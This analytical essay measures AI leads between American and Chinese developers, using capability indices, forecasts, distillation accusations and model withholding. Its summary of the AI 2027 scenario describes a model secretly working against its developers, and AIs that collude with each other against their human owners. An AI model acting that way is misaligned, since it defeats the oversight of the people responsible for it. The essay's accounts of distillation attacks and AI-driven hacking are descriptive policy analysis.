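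The calendar lag grows more slowly than the catch-up time. When the leader reaches the milestone, the follower is where the leader was six months earlier, so the lag has grown from three months to six, while the catch-up time is already twelve months. If the follower takes twice as long over every stretch of the path, acceleration changes none of these times, but it widens the capability gap during the wait. With r = 2 and the vertical date as the milestone, the leader would be 6.5 times as capable as the follower one month before that date, compared with four times as capable if the follower had kept the leader's pace.

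Better researchers could partly make up for fewer chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that 1,000 times as much research talent would make progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers would lack the computing power to test their ideas. If speed rises as a fixed power of talent, this estimate implies that four times the talent would almost double the speed, nearly enough to make up for progressing at half the pace. Yet the project, in explaining why it expects the United States to stay ahead, concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would barely matter. Such an advantage helps only while people do the research, because once AI does it, a country with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

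### The lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, tells the story of an intelligence explosion month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. At the outset other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and in early 2026 DeepCent is about six months behind.

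*AI 2027* describes the pace of research with a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in algorithms in one month as it would in ten without AI. The last two columns show how much research time without AI would match leads of three and six months if the multiplier had held throughout.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | Three months' progress, at the pace without AI | Six months' progress, at the pace without AI |
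|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3 | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| March 2027 | 4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| June 2027 | 10 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| August 2027 | 25 | 6.25 years | 12.5 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 12.5 years | 25 years |

At a 25-fold speed-up, a lead of three to six months is therefore worth 6 to 12 years of progress in algorithms. It is worth only about 3 to 6.5 years of overall AI progress, because about half of normal progress comes from more computing power, which the scenario doesn't speed up. The figure is also lower because OpenBrain doesn't reach the 25-fold speed-up until August. If the multiplier rose smoothly between the dates in the table, OpenBrain made about three and a half years' worth of progress in algorithms in the previous three months, and a little under five years' worth in the previous six.

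The progress multipliers are far smaller than the growth in research labour because experiments also need computing power, and OpenBrain has too little of it. In March, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier is only 4. In September, it runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is a better researcher than any human, at about 50 times human speed, and the multiplier is 50.

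DeepCent catches up partly because Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, then OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had reached in June. The lag at this decisive point is shorter than the three to six months that the AI Futures Project gives in its summary of the scenario.

*AI 2027* also depicts DeepCent progressing at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. Even with equal resources, DeepCent would be somewhat slower on any given day, because progress is accelerating and it is two months behind. Its lag would stay at two months if it took as long as OpenBrain over each stage, but would grow to three and a half by November if it took twice as long. In the version of the story where OpenBrain keeps going, the lag in November is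 three months.

The size of the capability gap depends as much on the pace of the intelligence explosion as on the lag. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from an AI that outperforms the best programmers in March to one that far outperforms people at every mental task in December. In December, a follower six months behind on the same path would be where OpenBrain was in June, when a few human researchers were still useful. AI 2027 says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, a six-month lag would leave the follower only as far behind as a lag of about five weeks does in the scenario.

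### How the lead shapes both endings

The story branches in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they want to stop using it. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. China fears that the United States could soon overthrow its government, and it offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders turn the offer down, asking the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" By November the longer lead has become the reason not to stop, though in October the reason was that the lead was short. The United States never gets to use its advantage, because Agent-4's successor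 and DeepCent's AI each have their own goals and agree to support each other against their human owners.

In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, and trains a more transparent model that speeds it up only 20-fold. By December DeepCent has caught up. A two-month lead thus allows roughly two months of caution. OpenBrain gets ahead again because the President makes its American rivals sell it most of their chips, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold.

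In July the two AIs negotiate a settlement without either side defeating the other. The American AI gets most of the resources in space because its side is somewhat stronger, but DeepCent's AI still gets a share.

The scenario is weak evidence about how long real leads will last, because the lag, the date of the theft and the shares of computing power are assumptions. It does show that the same two-month lead can be seen as a reason to hurry or as time to use for safety work. The scenario favors the choice to slow down but doesn't recommend either ending as a plan.

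### Later changes of forecast

Even in April 2025, the *AI 2027* team treated 2027 as an early date for the intelligence explosion, not as its central estimate. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile of speed.

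In July 2025 the group added a note to *AI 2027* saying that changes to its model had pushed back by a year and a half the median date for an AI that outperforms the best programmers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by about as much. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

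The date of the intelligence explosion affects the size of the lead because China is building its own chip industry. The AI Futures Project expected Chinese chipmakers to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, but thought China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s. With weak enforcement of American export controls, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it thought the United States could have a strong lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or later.

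## How far behind the followers have been, 2023 to 2026

The lags in *AI 2027* are assumptions, but several organisations have measured real ones since 2023. Most compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Their estimates mostly fall between four and eight months. Frontier progress also sped up sharply in late 2024, which gives a first, rough test of how acceleration affects a lag.

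### How the ECI works

No AI model has taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks become too easy for new models. Like Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI therefore chooses a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually got. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises beyond that. Anthropic uses its own version of the scale. As scaling01 points out, that version implies a score slightly below 50% for Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the model scored 50.4%.

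Epoch sets the ECI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The other scores are estimates, and some are imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval, for example, runs from 121 to 130. Scores also change as new results are added. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between two of Epoch's datasets.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that set a record on release, and found that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A straight line fits the faster period well up to June 2026, so the pace rose once and did not keep rising as it would under growth laws with strong feedback.

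### Seven months, four months and eight points

Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023.

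Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so open models lag behind closed ones by a similar amount. Epoch AI put this lag at three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11).

The two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent, because at 14 points a year the frontier needs almost seven months to gain 8 points. Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch's lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Epoch re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. An open model that is probably worse can pass this test. If the test instead requires the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. The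 frontier's faster recent pace explains much of the remaining month. It gained nearly 12 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and at that rate 8 points take just under six months.

Epoch likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The same gap can therefore be estimated at anywhere from four months to more than eight. Epoch also thinks its figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

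### The lag before and after the change of pace

The frontier sped up from 6 points a year to 14. If followers stay a fixed number of months behind, as the log-gap law predicts, the gap in points should then have grown by a factor of about 2.3. If they stay a fixed number of points behind, the lag in months should have shrunk by that factor. The table tests these predictions on the scores Epoch used in September 2026, averaging over every day in each period. On each day, the lag is the time since an American model first beat the best Chinese score to date.

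| Period | Average gap in points | Average lag in months | Average lag if scores within one point count as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 8.4 | 12 | 9 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 6 |

The followers' lag fell by a third or more, while the gap in points changed little. Taken at face value, this means that acceleration shortened the lag but left the followers about as far behind in capability.

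The data are too weak to establish this. The American frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so a tiny difference in score could change the lag by a year. In June 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.3, just under GPT-4's 126.2. If it was really below GPT-4, it was almost 15 months behind. If it was level, it was a little over three months behind, because no American model beat GPT-4 until February 2024. The 90% intervals for both scores are at least seven points wide, so nobody can tell which lag is right.

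Chinese developers were also still entering the field in 2023. Their gap shrank from about 24 points in September 2023 to under 5 a year later, for reasons that had little to do with the pace of the frontier. If the earlier period starts in May 2024 instead, its average gap is 4.4 points, and the gap grew by more than half after the pace changed. Whether the gap in points widened or narrowed therefore depends on the starting date.

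The lag also grew by two to three months between the last two periods, although the frontier's pace was the same in both. Swings of that size would hide all but a large effect of pace on the lag. Under the logistic law, the lag would lengthen when progress sped up. There is no sign of this in the record, but the data are not enough to tell whether the lag stayed the same or shrank.

The new pace came from a single large advance, which took about four months to spread. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. Before R1, the gap had jumped from under 5 points to between 8 and 14, or two to three times its earlier size. R1 cut it to 3 points.

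### A second test in cyber security

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Progress had meanwhile sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

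At the slower pace, a leader six to ten months ahead can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the follower can. With a lag of four to seven months at the faster pace, the ratio is 1.8 to 2.8. The lag shrank by about a third, but the ratio stayed level or rose slightly.

This looks like the bounded case, in which the lag shrinks in step with the doubling time, but the match is loose. The 4.7-month doubling time covers the whole period since late 2024, so it overlaps with the 2025 lags. Two newer American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also did far better than either trend implied. If they mark a faster pace, the ratio of lag to doubling time is already higher.

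UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi-K3 together in July 2026. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi-K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a benchmark of turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. But Kimi-K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious stage, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

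In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi-K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven. Kimi-K3 was therefore further behind in completing the attack than in average steps, where it reached about 60% of the best American models' total. The testers did not convert these results into a lag in months.

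### Six weeks behind, or five months

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 judged that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The Chinese model Kimi-K3 seemed to confirm this in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites. The article also said American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead.

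scaling01's lag of about five months for Kimi-K3 came from the ECI. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the model was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American models nearest to it in score. The ECI estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5, but Epoch's later score of 157.3 falls between the same two American models, so the estimate stands.

The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, which compresses the gaps between strong models. This distorts fitted trends but cannot explain the difference between lags of 1.5 and five months, because a lag depends only on how an index ranks the models. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

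The choice of benchmarks matters more. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi-K3 is strong at both. The ECI also includes benchmarks where Kimi-K3 is weaker, such as FrontierMath. The model's developer, Moonshot AI, published results on a set of 35 benchmarks that favored it even more. Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cyber security.

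DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with American models two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were not public, and the American lead was large on both. GPT-5.5 scored 79% to DeepSeek's 46% on abstract puzzles, and 78% to 44% on rewriting programs in another programming language. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.5 times DeepSeek's on each of these, but only 2.7 times on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified, two well-known public benchmarks. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, although the private ones also measure different skills.

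DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, just below GPT-5, which is consistent with CAISI's assessment. But the eight-month lag applies only to that model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it scored 151.0 on the ECI, a lag of five months.

Percentages can exaggerate a change as well as hide a gap. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that the Chinese shortfall fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. The shortfall therefore fell by a third in one month, while the average gap between the best models on the ECI fell by about a tenth over the same month, from 9.6 points to 8.7.

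### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons date a model from its release, but developers can use their models earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. scaling01 estimates its score at 161, almost five points above the best model publicly available in late February.

Counting the hidden model from February barely changes Kimi-K3's lag. The American frontier would have passed Kimi-K3's level on 24 February instead of 5 March, which makes the lag 4.7 months instead of 4.4. But the catch-up time grows by the full six weeks, and the gap in the meantime grows by several points. A strong hidden model is far above the follower's level, so it mainly affects how far the follower still has to go.

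Followers also look closer than they are when the leader holds back finished models. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were doing this because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but no outsider has measured the unreleased models on either side.

### Checking the forecast

scaling01's forecast of March 2027 for matching Mythos Preview was for Chinese models as a group. For the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, the central dates were earlier: 23 December 2026 for Moonshot AI and 31 December for Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models. Both imply a catch-up time of just under nine months.

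Those dates are still a few weeks away in early December 2026. None of the Chinese models that Epoch had scored by mid-August reached 161. Kimi-K3 scored highest at 157.3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4.

Kimi-K3's final score makes the forecast look slightly pessimistic. Between R1 in January 2025 and Kimi-K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year. At that pace, Chinese developers would have gained the remaining 3.7 points by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. That lag would still be longer than Kimi-K3's, which was about five months.

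The leader has advanced faster than the trend implied. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November. Epoch's trend for reasoning models predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, and did not reach 174 until the following April. The frontier had gained 11.5 points in the five months since Fable 5, about twice the usual pace.

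A follower exactly seven months behind the American frontier on 11 November would have matched its mid-April level of 158.6 and trailed by about 15 points. In December 2025, the same lag meant a gap of 8 points. If this pace lasts, followers will have to shorten their lag by almost half to keep the gap from widening, though a single record does not establish a new trend.

In the newest measurement, which covers cyber security, the best open-weight model performed about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months before (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range from earlier in the year. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Ahmed named export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training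 of models on a stronger model's outputs, among the pressures on Chinese developers.

Large American companies have trailed too. In mid-August, Kimi-K3 scored higher than any model from Google, Meta or xAI, though its lead over Google's best model, which had 157.1, was within the margin of error. Google had enough chips and staff to gain nine points in a little over two months. By late October its Gemini 4 Argon had 166, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and behind only two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

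### Catching up where the gap is largest

A follower may close some gaps faster than others. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracked eight categories on LM Arena, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. LM Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like Elo ratings.

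The further a developer had trailed the best rival in a category, the more its new model tended to improve there. A gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

The calculation shows that developers improve most where they have fallen unusually far behind, after removing each developer's usual rate of improvement in a category and whatever affected everyone in that category in the same quarter. Because of those adjustments, it does not show that a developer closes half its overall gap with each release. Some of this catching up would happen by chance, since an unlucky score tends to be followed by a better one, but Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that noise alone does not account for it.

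The leaderboard has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so multiple releases by the same few companies do not explain the crowding.

On this measure the gap narrowed during a period of fast progress, which counts against the idea that acceleration must widen it. But the votes reflect which answer people prefer, so two models can split the vote on everyday questions even if only one of them can break into a network. Raman and colleagues caution that differences on a leaderboard may not match differences in real use, and that they have not shown that competition causes followers to catch up.

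### What seven months are worth

Time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI models can complete, make these lags more concrete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, long estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but in November 2026 it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows the ratio of the leader's time horizon to the follower's, assuming both follow the same path.

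| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Epoch put the average lag for Chinese models at seven months. If the leader's models could complete 24-hour tasks, a follower with that lag would be at 12 hours at the old pace and a little over six at the new one. To stay at half the leader's time horizon at the new pace, the follower would have to cut its lag to 3.6 months. The only estimates that low for 2026 come from a developer's own benchmarks or from the Artificial Analysis index.

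## Copying, stealing and withholding the leader's models

During the period for which leads have been measured, followers could buy access to most of the leaders' models. Parker Whitfill has argued that such access could cancel the advantage of recursive self-improvement. For example, a leader might train one model, which trains a second, which trains a third. If the leader then sells access to the third, a follower can use it to train a fourth. The follower never paid to develop the first two, so it has spent far less on research than the leader, and it may even end up ahead. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that the leader could stop its model from helping competitors by legal or technical means.

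Others replied that the leader doesn't have to sell its third model. It could keep the best one for its own research and sell weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or only the products that its AI makes. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, since running a large team of AI researchers may take a lot of computing power. OpenAI already withholds the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users so that competitors can't train on it.

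All these measures assume that the leader controls who runs the model. One reply conceded that someone would probably steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief gets the third model whether or not the leader sells it, and can run it without limits and read all its reasoning.

Whitfill's argument better explains why a lead might vanish than why it might reverse. The leader had the third model first and still has it, so the follower gets ahead only if it trains the fourth model faster, which is difficult with fewer chips.

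### One transfer can erase many months

In the economists' models, a follower absorbs some of what the leader knows each month. It has to understand each idea and fit it into its own work, so 3,000 ideas take longer to absorb than 300. A finished AI model contains the results of the research behind it, and copying the file takes about as long whether that research took two months or two years. The copy doesn't explain how to train such a model, but once AI does the research, a follower with the copy has the same AI researcher as the leader.

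Suppose a follower is twelve months behind, does no research, and obtains the leader's newest model every six months, starting in January. The January transfer cuts its lag to zero. The lag then grows by a month every month and reaches six months in July, when the next transfer cuts it to zero again. The table also shows a follower that uses the stolen model to do research at half the leader's pace.

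| Months since the last transfer | Lag without research | Lag with research at half pace | Capability ratio without research, doubling every four months | Capability ratio without research, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 months | 1 month | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 months | 2 months | 2 | 16 |
| Just under 6 | 6 months | 3 months | 2.8 | 64 |

The lag follows the same pattern however fast progress is, but the capability gap that opens between transfers depends on the rate of progress. If capability doubles every month, a follower that was level with the leader in January has a sixty-fourth of the leader's capability by July. To keep the leader's capability below 2.8 times its own, the follower would have to steal a new model every six weeks.

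How fast the lag grows back depends on how many chips the follower has. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only a tenth as many copies of a stolen model. Under the growth law from Davidson and colleagues, it would progress at 10% to 32% of the leader's pace, depending on how much the AI researchers duplicate each other's work. Its lag would grow back to between 4 and 5.5 months by the next transfer. A follower with as many chips as the leader would stay level after a single theft, if the stolen model could do all the research.

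Distillation copies a model only in part. Suppose each round of it closes a share s of the logarithmic gap, and a round takes place every T months. If the leader's capability grows at a steady exponential rate and the follower does nothing else, the lag eventually peaks just before each round at

T / s.

If the follower closes half the gap every six months, the lag swings between six and twelve months. If it closes half every four months, the lag swings between four and eight months, which is the range of most estimates of the real lag. A follower that copied less and did more research of its own could have the same lag, so we can't infer from the lag alone how much copying contributes.

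### What American developers have counted

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

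Anthropic later added Alibaba to the list. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Washington think tank SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. Anthropic attributed over 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba, over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Alibaba exchanges took place over about six weeks in spring 2026. SCSP cautions that the figures are Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and that they cover different periods.

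The number of exchanges seems a poor predictor of how much a follower gains. Moonshot made about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba, but its Kimi-K3 scored slightly higher on the ECI than Alibaba's best model. SCSP reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Followers can evidently start copying almost immediately, so most of the delay must come from collecting the answers, training on them and testing the result.

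In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from, and used software that switched to another route if one closed. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and concluded that it significantly speeds up development. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

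Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it to train later versions of V3, though only after the period the agencies give.

There is a similar dispute about Kimi-K3. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, as White House officials had already alleged in July. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the two releases (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). scaling01 puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before Kimi-K3's. Even 37 days is very short for training a whole model, but it may be enough for the last stages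 of training, and the agencies list techniques from those stages among what they say Moonshot copied. If so, Fable 5 may have improved Kimi-K3 without explaining most of what it can do.

### How much distillation explains

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, November 2026). In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

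An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and neither estimated how much distillation contributed.

The Chinese government rejects the accusation. Its foreign ministry called it a smear, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese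 companies. An American official told Reuters that, in private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft but had made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Such borrowing doesn't necessarily help the follower, because a leader that can use its rivals' published improvements keeps more of its lead.

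American companies have counted exchanges and accounts, but these counts don't show how many months a follower would lose without them. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without American outputs, which only the followers can do. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, suggests measuring what proportion of each foreign release depends on publicly available American models, and admits that its own view is speculation. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that copiers can produce similar models to sell more cheaply but cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). His statement suggests that s is below 1 but gives no estimate of its value.

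Distillation is only one of the ways American work reaches China. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes gains from smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the help Chinese researchers get from American models in their daily work. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

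There are signs that the gap has reopened as American companies restrict access, but much of the apparent change comes from a revision to the index used to measure it. In early December the Chinese commentator 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), noted that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. He argued that American companies are trying to slow the spread of their capabilities, which forces followers to rely more on their own models, chips and methods. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, however, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one.

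### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model can find flaws in software and chain them into attacks without human help. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. Two months of fixes at that pace would equal more than three years at the 2025 rate. Firefox is a favourable example, though, and many of the bugs may never have been useful to an attacker.

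Other American developers caught up within weeks, at least on a general index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released later in April, scored about the same on the ECI as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. By early summer Anthropic itself was selling Fable 5, whose score in SCSP's report is slightly higher. No Chinese model that Epoch had scored by mid-August matched Mythos Preview, and forecasts put the full catch-up time at seven to eleven months.

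The partners therefore had much less time than the Chinese lag suggests. Their head start over attackers lasted only until someone anywhere sold a model with similar hacking skills and weak enough safeguards. One company can withhold a model only as long as its nearest competitor is behind or equally cautious.

Withholding models also costs a company money. Christiano objected to Kokotajlo that a company pays for its research by letting others use its technology, and Anthropic lists revenue as one of the advantages that let American companies buy more chips than Chinese ones. This cost rises as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every month and a company sells only two-month-old models, its customers get a quarter of its best model's capability. They may well prefer a competitor that sells its newest model.

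The benefit of withholding is that a follower that relies entirely on copying released models falls two months further behind. In the six-month example without research, its lag would vary from two to eight months instead of zero to six. But this works only against buyers, because someone who steals the weights from the developer's computers can take the unreleased model.

Withholding a model also limits outside scrutiny. Few outsiders could test Mythos Preview, so analysts had to estimate its score. The UK's AISI did test it, so a developer can withhold a model from customers and still let government testers examine it. Hiding a model's reasoning deprives independent researchers of evidence about how it reached its answers. Altering answers for suspected distillers, as the security agencies advise, could mislead users whom the developer wrongly suspects.

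### Anthropic's case for closing the routes

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close through two workarounds: they use American chips, either smuggled in or accessed remotely in foreign data centres, and they use American models, both for distillation and as research tools. If the United States and its allies stopped both, Anthropic thinks they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its favourable scenario, China would not have AI comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In its unfavourable scenario, both workarounds continue and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

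A lead of 12 to 24 months would produce a much larger capability gap than today's lead of seven months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the leader and follower were on the same path, the leader's time horizon would be 3.8 times as long as the follower's with a seven-month lead, 10 times as long with a 12-month lead and about 100 times as long with a 24-month lead.

Anthropic's argument is mostly about chips. It cites one estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that the United States would have about 11 times China's computing power if it tightened its restrictions. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this loop to strengthen as models do more of the research. This is a plausible account of why a lead would grow, but the paper doesn't derive the figure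 of 12 to 24 months from a model of progress. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and would gain from the policies it recommends, such as a law making distillation attacks explicitly illegal.

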